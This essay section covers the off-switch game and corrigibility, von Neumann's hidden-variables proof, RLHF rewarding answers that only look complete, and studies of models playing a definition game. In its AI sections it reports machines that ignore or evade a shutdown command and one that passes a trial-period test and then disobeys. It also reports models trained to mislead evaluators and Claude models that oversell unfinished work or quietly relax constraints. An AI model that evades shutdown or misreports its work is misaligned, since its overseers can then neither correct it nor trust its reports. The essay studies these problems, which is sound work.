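A part that looks empty after renaming may still be a good one. McDermott asked researchers to make a case for G0034, and some of them could have succeeded. Tarski's rules, for example, still work after renaming for logicians who ask whether all the sentences in a set could be true together. These logicians can let each name refer to anything they like, so they lose nothing if "refers to" becomes G0034. The change matters only to people who want to know what reference is. Field agreed that the rules provide exactly the kind of account of truth that logicians need for such work.

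### The off-switch game

Renaming helps less in mathematics, where the placeholder may already be a symbol. A probability called p looks exact even if nobody knows how to find its value.

A machine that pursues a goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it cannot achieve the goal once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies how to give a machine a reason to cooperate with attempts to correct it or shut it down, without building in a special rule. AI safety researchers call a machine that cooperates in this way "corrigible".

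In the game, a machine is considering an action that may be good or bad for a human. It can take the action without asking her, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for her to either let it proceed or switch it off. The machine aims to do as well as possible by her values, but it is uncertain what they are. It has a prior, a set of probabilities for how much the action is worth to her.

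Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and that switching off is worth 0. Acting at once has an expected value of

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.

A perfectly rational human who knows what she wants allows the action when it is good and presses the switch when it is bad. Deferring to her is therefore worth

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

The machine gains 4 by leaving the switch alone, which is the expected loss that the human prevents. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved more generally that if the human is rational, deferring to her is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the action could be good or bad and the machine assigns some probability to each. Deferring helps because the human's decision is evidence of what she values.

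People make mistakes, however. Let the human make the wrong choice at a rate e, whether the action is good or bad. She then allows a good action with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e, so deferring is worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e = 6 − 10e.

The value of deferring falls below 2 once the human's error rate, e, exceeds 0.4. At 0.45 she is still right more often than a coin flip would be, but deferring is worth only 1.5, so by its own calculation the machine does better if it bypasses her.

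The result depends just as much on p, the probability the machine assigns to the action being good. Acting is worth 20p − 10, and deferring is worth 10p − 10e. For any p above one half, deferring is better only if e is less than 1 − p. The table shows the results for a human who errs 5% of the time.

| Machine's probability that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring | Error rate above which acting is better |
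| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 | 2 | 5.5 | 0.4 |
| 0.9 | 8 | 8.5 | 0.1 |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.4 | 0.01 |

All these values come from the machine's own estimates, which may be wrong. If 60% of such actions are good but the machine estimates 99%, it will bypass the human and achieve 2 on average, when deferring would have achieved 5.5. Overestimating the human's error rate can have the same effect. If she errs 5% of the time but the machine estimates 45%, it will act without her even if it correctly estimates that 60% of the actions are good.

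The original problem was to build a machine that lets its designers switch it off when it has gone wrong. In the game, a machine will do this if it has good estimates of how likely it is to be wrong and how likely the human is to be wrong. Designers who could guarantee both estimates would have solved much of the original problem. The game takes them as given, so the difficulty has moved into the machine's prior and its model of the human.

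### What the game's authors declared

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that a rational human is a strong assumption and gave a case where it fails, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. They thought that a car designer who gave the toddler a prominent off switch would be acting irresponsibly.

They then analysed a human who errs more often when less is at stake. In their formula, she allows an action worth U with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means a less reliable human. If β is 5, she makes the wrong choice about 12% of the time when the action is worth 10 or −10, and about 45% of the time when it is worth 1 or −1. This assumption is convenient for a machine's designers because her mistakes tend to be minor. It would not fit an operator who has been deceived about a dangerous action.

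"The Off-Switch Game" mainly recommends giving machines "an appropriate level of uncertainty about their objectives", and it spends a section on what level is appropriate. A machine with too little uncertainty is hard to correct, and one with too much is of little use. The paper also notes that in its game, the human's decision is the machine's only source of information about her values. If the machine could learn about them in some other way, it might have a reason to disable the switch first, learn what it needed, and then decide. The paper leaves the effects of incorrect models for future work.

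Given these warnings, the mistake is to read the game as a full solution. A language model asked how to build an AI that won't resist shutdown might reply that designers should make it uncertain about human preferences, because uncertainty gives it an incentive to defer. This summarizes the theorem fairly, and the model could even include the figures 2 and 6. But unless the reply also mentions the prior and the human's error rate, readers won't learn from it that a machine with ample uncertainty might still ignore the switch.

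*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the original paper's results to any beliefs the machine may have and any pattern of human error, and criticises the specific distributions used in the original as typically unrealistic. Its main theorem shows that the machine's choice depends on only five statistics, but designers still have to make sure that the machine has the right values for those statistics.

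### Carey's sign error

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines what happens when the machine's model is wrong. CIRL (cooperative inverse reinforcement learning) is the wider theory that includes the off-switch game. In Carey's example, a machine chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability, depending on the human's preferences. In one machine out of ten, a programmer's sign error makes the machine count the −50 as +54.

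The faulty machine is uncertain about the human's preferences, as the theory recommends. But it values the risky action at either 2 or 54, and both are more than 1, so it takes that action whatever she advises and whatever it learns about her preferences. In half of these cases, or 5% of the total, the result is a loss of 50, which contributes −2.5 to the expected value. The other 95% can contribute at most 0.95 × 2 = 1.9, so the human should expect a loss however well she plays.

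An off switch doesn't help if the machine decides whether to obey it, because a faulty machine still calculates that the risky course is better than shutting down. Carey then supposed that the programmers hard-code the machine to shut down on command. The human can now ask for the safe action and, if the machine ignores her, order it to stop. She gets 1 if the machine works, as nine in ten do, and 0 if it is faulty, for an average of 0.9.

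This works only as long as the machine cannot avoid receiving the command. If a faulty machine can avoid it, it will. The programmers might offer a large reward for shutting down, but then working machines will also shut down and accomplish nothing. Or they might set the reward for shutting down equal to what the machine would have expected from continuing. In the simplest version, the machine leaves the switch alone if avoiding it would slightly reduce its reward, and avoids it if doing so would bring slightly more, for example by letting it use the switch's parts for something else.

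The earlier theorems are correct, but they assume that the machine draws the right conclusions about the human's values from what she does. Carey's faulty machine does not, and more observation will not correct it. He accepted that the theorems would apply to a system whose prior and reward function had no errors. But he objected that people need a shutdown button for when their other precautions have failed, and a mistake in the prior or the reward function may be one of those failures.

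A test meant to detect a bad model may fail because of the same flaw that makes the model bad. Smitha Milli and colleagues had proposed that a machine obey the human for a trial period while it checks how well its model predicts her orders. If the predictions are poor, it defers to her from then on. Carey imagined a machine whose model treats a good action and a bad one as the same action. It predicts her orders perfectly and passes the test. After the trial, it performs the bad version whenever it chooses that action, so if the good version was shutting down, it will ignore every shutdown command.

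The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) records a debate over whether a machine's readiness to overrule people in this framework is a feature or a bug. It is arguably a feature when the prior of 0.6 is correct and the human really does err 45% of the time, because a machine that acts alone then gets her 2 on average instead of 1.5. Most parents would also want the car to overrule the toddler. The disagreement is about whether designers can rely on the machine's estimates when somebody tries to switch it off, which is when there is most reason to doubt them. Making the machine more uncertain is only a partial remedy. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) notes that this lowers performance, and Carey's faulty machine would need to be uncertain about the sign in its reward function, which nobody had thought to question.

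Carey instead wanted a small shutdown module, simple enough for programmers to verify, that would work even when much of the rest of the system was wrong. The machine should also have no incentive to remove or evade the module. This is another decomposition, and eliminating that incentive looks like the hard part, since none of the rewards he tried had reliably done so without making the machine useless. He left open how to make a machine properly indifferent to being shut down, but he thought it quite feasible to describe a system within the CIRL framework that meets all his requirements.

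Some later work no longer relies on one measure of value to produce both useful behaviour and acceptance of shutdown. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) argues that, across a class of problems in which an agent can switch itself off or tamper with its rewards, no single reward function can satisfy all five criteria for corrigibility that Soares and others set out in 2015. It proposes several rewards in strict order of priority, so that the safety rewards rule out certain actions before the task reward counts. Such an agent could accept shutdown without doubting the value of its task, but its designers would still have to specify the safety rewards correctly.

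## A proof whose assumption excluded the hard case: von Neumann on hidden variables

Carey objected that the off-switch theorems are correct but assume away the situation people worry about. In 1932 the mathematician John von Neumann published a proof in quantum mechanics with a similar weakness. For decades, many physicists believed that it settled a question it had left open. Scholars now agree on what the proof fails to show, but they still argue about whether von Neumann thought it showed more.

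### Could quantum randomness be ignorance?

Quantum mechanics usually predicts only probabilities. If physicists prepare a thousand particles in the same way and make the same measurement on each, the results may differ, and the theory predicts only the frequency of each result. Perhaps the particles differed from the start in some way that the theory doesn't describe. Physicists call such properties hidden variables.

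The idea had already worked for gases. Physicists explained the pressure of a gas by the motions of its molecules, and they used statistics only because they couldn't follow every molecule. Dieks (2018) notes in *Von Neumann's Impossibility Proof* that von Neumann mentioned this success before asking whether quantum mechanics could be explained in a similar way.

A hidden-variable theory has to give each particle definite values and still reproduce the quantum probabilities when we average over many particles. A proof that hidden variables are impossible must therefore rule out every theory that does this.

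### Four assumptions

Quantum mechanics represents each physical quantity by an operator, a mathematical object from which physicists calculate the quantity's possible results. Mermin and Schack (2018), in *Homer nodded*, set out the four assumptions of the proof under von Neumann's own labels:

- A′: Every physical quantity has an average value in any group of particles, and a quantity that can't be negative has an average that isn't negative.
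- B′: The average of a sum of quantities is the sum of their averages, even if nobody can measure those quantities together.
- I: Each quantity corresponds to exactly one operator, and a function of the quantity (its square, for example) corresponds to the same function of the operator.
- II: A sum of quantities corresponds to the sum of their operators.

B′ is trivial for quantities that we can measure together, because we can add the two results for each particle and then take the average. It is less obvious for other quantities, such as the energy of an electron in an atom, which is von Neumann's example and is discussed in Bub's *Von Neumann's 'No Hidden Variables' Proof* (2010). One part of the energy depends on the electron's momentum and the other on its position. In quantum mechanics we can't measure momentum and position together, so physicists find the energy by a different experiment,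 from the frequency of the light the atom emits. The average energy is still the sum of the averages of the two parts.

Von Neumann used the four assumptions to derive a formula for averages, Exp(R) = Tr(UR). R is the operator for the quantity, U is an operator that describes the group of particles, and Tr means adding up the diagonal entries of the product, written as a matrix. He then showed that no choice of U makes the result of every measurement certain. But if hidden variables existed, we could in principle sort particles into subgroups with the same hidden values, and every result within each subgroup would be certain. Von Neumann concluded that "the present system of quantum mechanics would have to be objectively false" if any non-statistical description were possible.

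### The spin calculation

The weakness is easiest to see with spin, a property that makes particles such as electrons act like tiny magnets. A physicist can measure a particle's spin in a given direction by sending the particle through a magnet that points that way. The particle swerves to one side or the other, and the physicist records +1 or −1. Measuring the spin in another direction requires turning the magnet, so nobody can measure the spin in both directions at once.

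Mermin (1993), in *Hidden Variables and the Two Theorems of John Bell*, considers a particle's spin in two directions at right angles, x and y. If the spin has a definite value of +1 or −1 in each direction, the two values can only add up to −2, 0 or 2.

The operators add like arrows. An arrow of length 1 along x and another along y combine into a diagonal arrow of length √2. The sum of the two operators therefore corresponds to √2 times the spin along the diagonal. A magnet turned to the diagonal gives +1 or −1, as it does in any direction, so this quantity is always √2 or −√2, about ±1.41.

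In a subgroup of particles with identical hidden values, every particle gives the same result in any one measurement, so the average equals that result. If averages add in this subgroup, as B′ requires, then the individual values must add too, and 1.41 or −1.41 would have to equal −2, 0 or 2. That is impossible, so assuming B′ excludes definite values from the start.

B′ holds for every group of particles that quantum mechanics describes. Von Neumann also applied it to the imaginary subgroups, where nobody had evidence for it. As Mermin explains, if the values add in each particle, the averages must add too, but the averages can add even when the values don't.

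### A model that the proof should have ruled out

The physicist John Bell constructed such a case, a hidden-variable model for the spin of a single particle, in *On the Problem of Hidden Variables in Quantum Mechanics* (1966). Mermin later simplified the model.

Suppose we prepare particles whose spin along x is always +1. In Mermin's version, each particle also carries a hidden arrow of length 1 that points in a random direction. To find the result of a measurement, we add the hidden arrow to an arrow of length 1 along x. The result is +1 if the combined arrow lies within 90 degrees of the direction we are measuring, and −1 otherwise. The table shows the results of this rule.

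| Share of particles | Spin along x | Spin along y | x and y values added | √2 times the diagonal spin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | +1 | +1 | 2 | 1.41 |
| 35.4% | +1 | −1 | 0 | 1.41 |
| 14.6% | +1 | −1 | 0 | −1.41 |
| Average | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The last two columns disagree for every particle, but their averages are the same. The percentages also match the quantum predictions for each measurement. The model works for any measurement direction and any way of preparing the spin, so hidden variables are possible for this simple system.

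Bell used his model only to show that von Neumann's argument could not exclude hidden variables at the level where von Neumann had considered them. He attached no physical significance to the model itself.

### Hermann, Bohm and Bell

Grete Hermann, a German mathematician and philosopher, had found the same gap three decades earlier. In a 1935 treatise, she wrote that the proof "stands or falls" with the assumption that averages add. She accepted that they add in any group of particles with the same wave function, the quantum description of their state. But if particles within that group differed in some new feature, nobody had shown that averages would still add among the particles that shared the feature. Taking this for granted meant assuming that no such feature affected the results, which was what von Neumann had set out to prove.

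In 1952 the American physicist David Bohm published a working hidden-variable theory in which particles always have definite positions and a wave guides their motion. Bub describes one of Bohm's examples, a particle at rest in a closed box. Measuring its momentum disturbs the wave and sets the particle moving one way or the other with equal probability, as quantum mechanics predicts. The experimenter therefore records a momentum that the particle didn't have beforehand, so the theory doesn't need the measured values for each particle to add up as B′ would require.

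Bohm had produced a counterexample to the claim that hidden variables were impossible, but a counterexample doesn't always show which assumption failed. Bohm said that von Neumann had considered too narrow a class of hidden variables. Bell thought this analysis lacked "clarity, or else accuracy", because it seemed to imply that some hidden variables had to be in the measuring apparatus, whereas Bell's own model puts them all in the particle. He added that if averages had to add in every subgroup, no hidden variables would work, wherever they were.

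Bell located the error in assumption B′. To measure the diagonal spin, an experimenter has to turn the magnet, and the result needn't be the sum of what two other experiments would have given. The averages add anyway, which is a peculiar fact about quantum states. A hidden-variable theory has to reproduce that fact for groups of particles, but it needn't hold for each particle.

### A second assumption, this time unstated

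Bell then asked what would happen if averages had to add only for quantities that we can measure together. This much more reasonable demand still rules out definite values for all but the simplest systems. Mermin gives a short proof for two particles. In the table, x₁ is the spin of the first particle along x, y₂ is the spin of the second along y, and x₁x₂ is the product of two spins, treated as a single quantity. Each entry can only be +1 or −1.

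| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Product of row |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Row 1 | x₁ | x₂ | x₁x₂ | +1 |
| Row 2 | y₂ | y₁ | y₁y₂ | +1 |
| Row 3 | x₁y₂ | x₂y₁ | z₁z₂ | +1 |
| Product of column | +1 | +1 | −1 | |

An experimenter can measure the three quantities in any one row or column together, and quantum mechanics predicts that the results will multiply to the product shown. If all nine quantities had definite values, multiplying the row products would give +1 as the product of all nine, but multiplying the column products would give −1, so no set of values can satisfy both.

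Bell also had doubts about his own version of the theorem, and wrote that the danger lay "not in the explicit but in the implicit assumptions". In Mermin's table, we assumed that each quantity has the same value whether we measure it with the others in its row or in its column. These are different experiments, because nobody can measure all the quantities in the row and the column at once, and in some hidden-variable theories the result depends on which one we perform.

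Mermin thought this assumption much more sensible than B′. In quantum mechanics, the probabilities for a quantity are the same whichever compatible quantities we measure alongside it, and an obvious explanation is that its value is the same too. So the second theorem is an important result about hidden variables, even though it doesn't exclude them all. But it is harder to notice what this theorem leaves out, because its assumption enters as soon as we put a single number in each cell, whereas von Neumann had written B′ down.

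### Why the gap took so long to become known

Bell's article appeared thirty-four years after von Neumann's book. The standard explanation for the delay is that physicists deferred to a great mathematician. *Grete Hermann* (2008) recounts that they kept citing the proof widely even though Hermann had refuted it. Mermin wrote that the proof had "beaten into submission" generations of graduate students who might have tried to construct hidden-variable theories, and wondered whether those who cited it had ever studied it.

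There is good evidence that some able physicists overestimated the proof. Louis de Broglie had proposed a hidden-variable theory in the 1920s. After Bohm revived his ideas, de Broglie admitted that he had thought von Neumann's theorem ruled out more than it did. As late as 1963, Josef-Maria Jauch and Constantin Piron wrote that the theorem had given the question of hidden variables an "early and rather decisive answer".

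But some of the delay had more ordinary causes. Bell recalled that he couldn't study the proof when Bohm's papers appeared because von Neumann's book wasn't yet in English. The translation came out in 1955. APS Physics, an online magazine of the American Physical Society, reports that a misfiled manuscript and unreturned mail held up Bell's article, which he wrote before his more famous paper of 1964.

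Dieks explains in detail why Hermann had so little influence. She sent an earlier version of her criticism to several leading physicists in 1933. Niels Bohr and Werner Heisenberg took it seriously, and their younger colleague Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker replied on Bohr's behalf. He conceded at once that the mathematics alone could not rule out a deterministic theory, but argued that there were strong physical reasons against one. By June 1934 Heisenberg had persuaded Hermann that the physical reasons were strong. Her 1935 treatise therefore criticised the proof but advised physicists not to look for hidden variables. It appeared in a specialised philosophical series, and her summary for a well-known science journal didn't mention von Neumann.

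This correspondence suggests that the proof alone didn't keep physicists away from hidden variables. Bohr's circle knew of Hermann's objection and still saw no need for such theories. When Bohm published his theory, Heisenberg, Wolfgang Pauli and Albert Einstein criticised it because measuring a particle's momentum in it doesn't reveal how the particle was already moving, but they didn't claim that von Neumann had proved it impossible.

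We don't know how many students gave up on hidden variables because of the proof, and Mermin cites no survey or testimony. Von Neumann's reputation may also have discouraged people from checking it, which de Broglie's admission makes plausible, but this is conjecture. The gap was probably harder to find because every step of the derivation was correct. To find it, a reader had to ask whether B′ was reasonable for particles with hidden values, and B′ looked like an established fact because it held for every state in quantum mechanics.

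### What did von Neumann claim?

In a 1988 magazine interview, Bell called the proof "not merely false but foolish". Bub and Dieks think he misread it. They argue that B′ is a definition, so it can't be false. Von Neumann pointed out that the sum of the spins along x and y has no clear meaning, because nobody can measure the two together. On Bub and Dieks's reading, he therefore defined the sum as the quantity whose average equals the sum of the two averages in every group of particles.

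In the table for a single spin, the column headed "x and y values added" is a sum in this sense. It averages 1, as B′ requires, but an experimenter who turns the magnet to the diagonal measures a different quantity. Assumption II, which says that the sum corresponds to the operator for the diagonal measurement, then fails. According to Bub and Dieks, von Neumann showed that a hidden-variable theory must break the usual connection between physical quantities and operators, and Bohm's theory does break it.

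Von Neumann's text supports them considerably. Just before the sentence about quantum mechanics being "objectively false", he wrote that I and II would have to fail if there were hidden variables. He also said that it would be an exaggeration to claim that causality was finished, and that quantum mechanics might turn out to be false. Bohm heard that von Neumann considered Bohm's theory correct and even elegant, though this is second-hand. But in the same passage von Neumann wrote that there was at present "no reason and no excuse" to go on talking about causality in nature.

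Mermin and Schack reply that II already lets us define the sum of two quantities as the quantity that corresponds to the sum of their operators, which here is the diagonal measurement. B′ is then a substantive claim about the average of that measurement, and it can be false for particles with hidden values. They point out that von Neumann's own derivation uses II to construct sums and then applies B′ to them. Even if he intended something else, B′ is open to question because this definition is available. He blamed I and II and seems never to have considered blaming B′, although one can drop it for the hidden subgroups without changing anything in ordinary quantum mechanics.

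The two sides are describing the same table. Von Neumann's assumptions require one quantity to be both the sum of the hidden values and what the diagonal magnet measures. A hidden-variable theory can have two different quantities with the same average, and it doesn't matter much which we call the sum. Bub and Dieks are right that von Neumann stated his assumptions openly and did not claim to exclude every conceivable theory. But Mermin and Schack identify a real omission, because von Neumann told readers that hidden variables would require giving up I and II, and never mentioned the less drastic option of giving up B′.

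On either reading, von Neumann did not prove hidden variables impossible. People also repeat the story that he simply blundered, which is incomplete. *Provability of Consistency* (2026), a paper on mathematical logic, cites the episode as a precedent for its own argument. It says that Dieks "recounts" the standard history, but Dieks summarized that history in order to dispute it.

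## Why AI systems can produce such frameworks without intending to mislead

Von Neumann and the physicists who repeated his claim about hidden variables seem to have believed it. A framework can leave out the hard part of a question without anyone trying to hide it. Language models might deceive people deliberately, but they can also leave out the hard part without intending to mislead, and the way developers train them makes this more likely on some questions than on others.

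### Training on apparent quality

A language model first learns to predict text, including the many definitions, plans and proofs that people have written. Its developers then train it to give answers that people approve of. One common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has four steps:

1. The model writes answers to a large number of questions.
2. People rate the answers, or choose the better of two.
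3. The developers train a second model, called a reward model, to imitate these judgements, because paying people to judge every answer would cost too much.
4. The first model writes more answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely.

Correctness affects what a model learns in training only through the score its answers receive. Any grader can check an answer to 17 × 24, so wrong answers score badly. When the question is what makes a law just, a grader with a few minutes can tell whether the answer is clear, well organised and free of obvious mistakes. But few graders know what the hard part of the question is, so few will notice if the answer omits it. An answer that only looks complete may therefore score as well as one that is complete, and better than one that admits a gap.

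Suppose a model writes 100 answers to a conceptual question. Ten deal with the hard part, 30 look complete but silently omit it, and 60 explicitly leave it open. The table shows which answers remain if training keeps only those a grader approves.

| Grader | Deals with the hard part | Silently omits it | Admits the gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (before training) | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| Approves whatever looks complete | 25% | 75% | 0% |
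| Also catches two thirds of the silent omissions | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Catches all the silent omissions | 100% | 0% | 0% |

If the grader judges answers by appearance, the share of good answers rises from 10% to 25%, so the developers can truthfully report an improvement. But the share with silent omissions rises from 30% to 75%, and the answers that would have warned the reader disappear. Graders could give credit for admitting a gap, but they would then have to distinguish a model that has found a real difficulty from one that has stopped early. These numbers are invented, and real training doesn't discard answers but gradually shifts their probabilities in the same direction.

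Automated graders have the same limitation. A program can test code by running it, but it can't test a definition of justice that way. If developers use another language model to grade the definition, the grade depends on whether that model can recognise a missing part.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish between whether an answer is correct, whether a person with limited time approves of it, and how the reward model scores it. A model that exploits a flaw found only in the automated score does little harm, because people notice. For example, one summarising model learned to score well on a standard automatic measure by producing barely readable summaries. A reward model trained on human judgements is a bigger problem because it can inherit human weaknesses, such as a tendency to approve of long or assertive answers. People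 may also approve of answers that exploit those weaknesses, including the developers who look over a few examples to see how training is going.

### Wen's experiment

To test whether this happens, Wen and colleagues used questions with known answers, so that they could compare what people approved with what was correct. In one task, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem. The program counted as correct if it passed every test for that problem, and problems had an average of 34 tests.

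The researchers used small models with about seven billion parameters. For the reading task, they ran RLHF twice, once with a reward model trained on people's judgements of arguments in this kind of task, and once with one trained on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model. People in a pilot study checked programs with an average of 2.4 simple tests, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. This crude rule matched human verdicts almost as well as different people's verdicts matched one another.

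The researchers then hired 35 experienced readers and 10 students who could program in Python. The readers had three minutes per question, with the passage in front of them. The students had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. None of the readers or students knew whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted, before and after |
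| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Approval rose in every case, but correctness hardly changed. With the task-specific reward model, readers were wrong 58.5% of the time on a two-way choice, which is worse than chance. Neither group put in less effort. Readers used their full three minutes both before and after training, and programmers spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests.

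Before RLHF, the reading model's wrong answers often contradicted themselves, for instance by defending one option at the start and the other at the end. After RLHF, its answers consistently supported whichever option it had picked, sometimes with invented statistics. The programs also became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow, so the students relied more on their own tests. In one case, the program written after RLHF passed all of an evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the full set, while the more readable program from before RLHF passed 58.3% of the full set and often failed the evaluator's first test.

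Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on correctness. Those models improved at the task and, when wrong, misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself. The researchers acknowledged that they had studied only two tasks and that people with more time or skill might have done better.

### What a re-examination found

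Chandna, Fluri and Carroll set out to build on this experiment and found problems in its code. Their paper, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reports that the reward models in the reading task received only the question, the two options and the argument, not the passage. They could therefore reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the passage.

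The model being trained had little more information to work with, because the code cut each passage to fewer than 500 tokens. When Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the cut passages with the originals, it classified 86 to 88% of the cut passages as no longer containing enough information to determine the answer. When they reran the original code, the trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

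They then repaired the setup with the general reward model. They gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer model that could read it, and made the model reason before it answered. RLHF now raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original setup it had stayed around 50%. The reward rose too, so the model was earning it by getting better at the task.

The original paper's first author told Chandna and colleagues that human judges in an earlier study had not seen the whole story either. The group replied that those judges had other sources of information. They also pointed out that the paper had not mentioned the cuts, even though the cuts weakened its claim to have studied a standard training procedure.

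This is a serious problem for the reading results, but the re-examination has its own limits. Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three setups and did not repeat the tests with human evaluators. In the programming task, the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the model's output to 384 tokens. They suspect that the token limit encouraged dense, unreadable code, but they did not retrain a model without it. They dispute whether this experiment shows how far ordinary training leads a model to mislead people, but they do not dispute that training on human approval gives it an incentive to do so.

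The faulty version may be the closer comparison for conceptual questions. A grader who judges an account of justice without knowing what makes the question hard is much like a reward model that scores an argument about a story it was not given. Developers can correct this in ordinary reading tasks by supplying the story, but for many conceptual questions they have nothing equivalent to supply.

One result of the comparison is less gloomy, however. When Chandna and colleagues kept the newer model but went back to the cut passages and the uninformed reward model, accuracy stayed close to chance as the reward rose, rather than falling as before. Training with an uninformed grader therefore needn't make a model worse, although it did little to improve this one. Nobody showed these answers to human evaluators, so we don't know whether they had become more persuasive.

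### One researcher's experience

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, has described similar behaviour in recent commercial models. In his April 2026 essay *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, he wrote that they often oversell their work, play down problems, and claim to have finished when they have not. This is one researcher's experience, mainly with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and he did not count how often it happened in a fixed set of tasks.

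In one of his examples, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program so that it could handle several operations without waiting for each to finish. The model wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests passed because nothing they tested had changed. In its summary, the model called this an "additive approach" that preserved compatibility. When Greenblatt asked whether it had done the conversion, it answered that it had not.

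Another case involved questions that were supposed to require several steps of reasoning, but in the first version the question itself gave away an intermediate answer. When Greenblatt asked to see some of the data, the model showed him a neat sample and mentioned no problem, but it identified this one immediately when he asked whether there were any issues. A model might likewise leave something out of a framework, even though it could name the omission if a reader asked.

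He also found that models given a hard task with vague or complicated constraints very often relaxed the constraints, sometimes without saying so. The easier version of the task was typically of no value to him. Pearson made the same kind of substitution, though openly, when he replaced causation with correlation.

Greenblatt was more critical of how the models handle work that is very hard to check, especially conceptual and writing tasks. He wrote that they "seem to barely try at all" on such work, and he often felt they were bullshitting. He suspected that the causes were partly different from those of the overselling.

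Greenblatt attributed the overselling mainly to grading. If graders penalise visible failures but miss skipped steps, a model does better in training by skipping the steps where it might visibly fail. He guessed that the models had picked up many separate habits that had been rewarded in training, and did not think they were carrying out a plan to deceive him. He had not seen Anthropic's models tell a clear and obviously intentional lie.

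His evidence fits this explanation but can't establish it. He had no access to the training data, and he admitted that in many cases he couldn't tell whether a model had bad habits or simply lacked the ability. He also used the models in unusual ways, often leaving them to work alone for long periods on tasks near the limit of what they could do. He expected people who work closely with a model on ordinary programming to see much less of this behavior. Some had told him that overselling was a smaller problem in Codex, OpenAI's programming system, though he had also heard that Codex was less competent at loosely specified tasks.

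Greenblatt saw about a 70% chance that within a year, by April 2027, the behaviour would be greatly reduced or at least no longer be among the main obstacles to using the models, and about a 45% chance that it would be virtually eliminated by then. These forecasts apply to tasks that are to future models what his were to Opus 4.5 and 4.6. But he thought it very likely that similar problems would persist on questions where experts often disagree, no program can check the result, and checking an answer is not much easier than producing one. Most questions that call for a conceptual framework fit that description.

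Greenblatt's reason is partly commercial. Companies lose customers if their models present unfinished programs as finished, so they have a strong incentive to collect better training data for programming. That data may do little to improve conceptual work. If companies instead find general methods that make good behavior on checkable tasks carry over to uncheckable ones, conceptual work could improve too. His forecast allows for either outcome.

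### The Counterexample Game

Philosophy students sometimes play a game in which one proposes a definition, another finds a counterexample, and the first repairs the definition. In *The Counterexample Game*, Drucker and Mahowald (2026) had language models play it, which gives a more controlled view of how models handle conceptual questions.

They chose 20 concepts, ten nouns and ten verbs, including "friend", "game", "expert", "to lie" and "to forgive". Drucker, a philosopher, wrote a simple first definition of each. A friend, for example, was "a person you like who also likes you". In every round, one copy of a model described a realistic case that the current definition would classify wrongly, and another copy revised the definition to deal with it. The second copy had instructions not to switch to another concept, make the definition trivial, or just list exceptions.

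In the longer of two experiments, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash took turns at random for 50 rounds. Drucker and Mahowald ran six such chains for each concept, for a total of 6,000 rounds. The models saw all the earlier rounds in half the chains and only the current definition in the rest. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated a sample of the definitions and counterexamples.

| | At the start | After 50 rounds |
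| --- | --- | --- |
| Average length of definition | 11 words | 95 words |
| Conciseness, out of 5 | 4.9 | 1.7 |
| Counterexamples rated valid | 48% | 9% |

The rated accuracy of the definitions rose modestly in the first two rounds and then stopped rising, although the models kept making the definitions longer for another 48 rounds. Access to the earlier rounds made little difference.

The first round could produce a good counterexample. A model objected to the starting definition of a game as an activity done for fun because a stressed professional poker player may not be having fun but is still playing a game. Another model response gave a bad counterexample to a definition of "neighbour" that required close proximity. It described a farming family whose nearest neighbours live two miles away, but two miles can count as close in the countryside, so the definition already covers the case.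 If a second model then revises the definition anyway, it adds words without fixing a real problem.

The fall from 48% to 9% could reflect a decline in the models' ability, but it could also reflect better definitions, which have fewer genuine counterexamples for even a perfect critic to find. The accuracy ratings suggest that this second explanation can't be the main one after round 2, since the definitions were no longer improving. Whatever the cause, the prompt asked for a counterexample in every round, and the models kept supplying them, and repairing definitions in response, even when about nine in ten were invalid.

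Drucker and Mahowald found that as models repaired their definitions to handle counterexamples, the longer definitions became more like lists, with special provisions for particular cases, even though the instructions said not to list exceptions. To accommodate the poker player, a model could add "or done professionally", but this addition handles only the case that prompted it. The philosopher Bernard Suits defined playing a game roughly as a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. His definition covers the poker player and the happy amateur for the same reason, and it can be applied to cases that nobody has raised yet.

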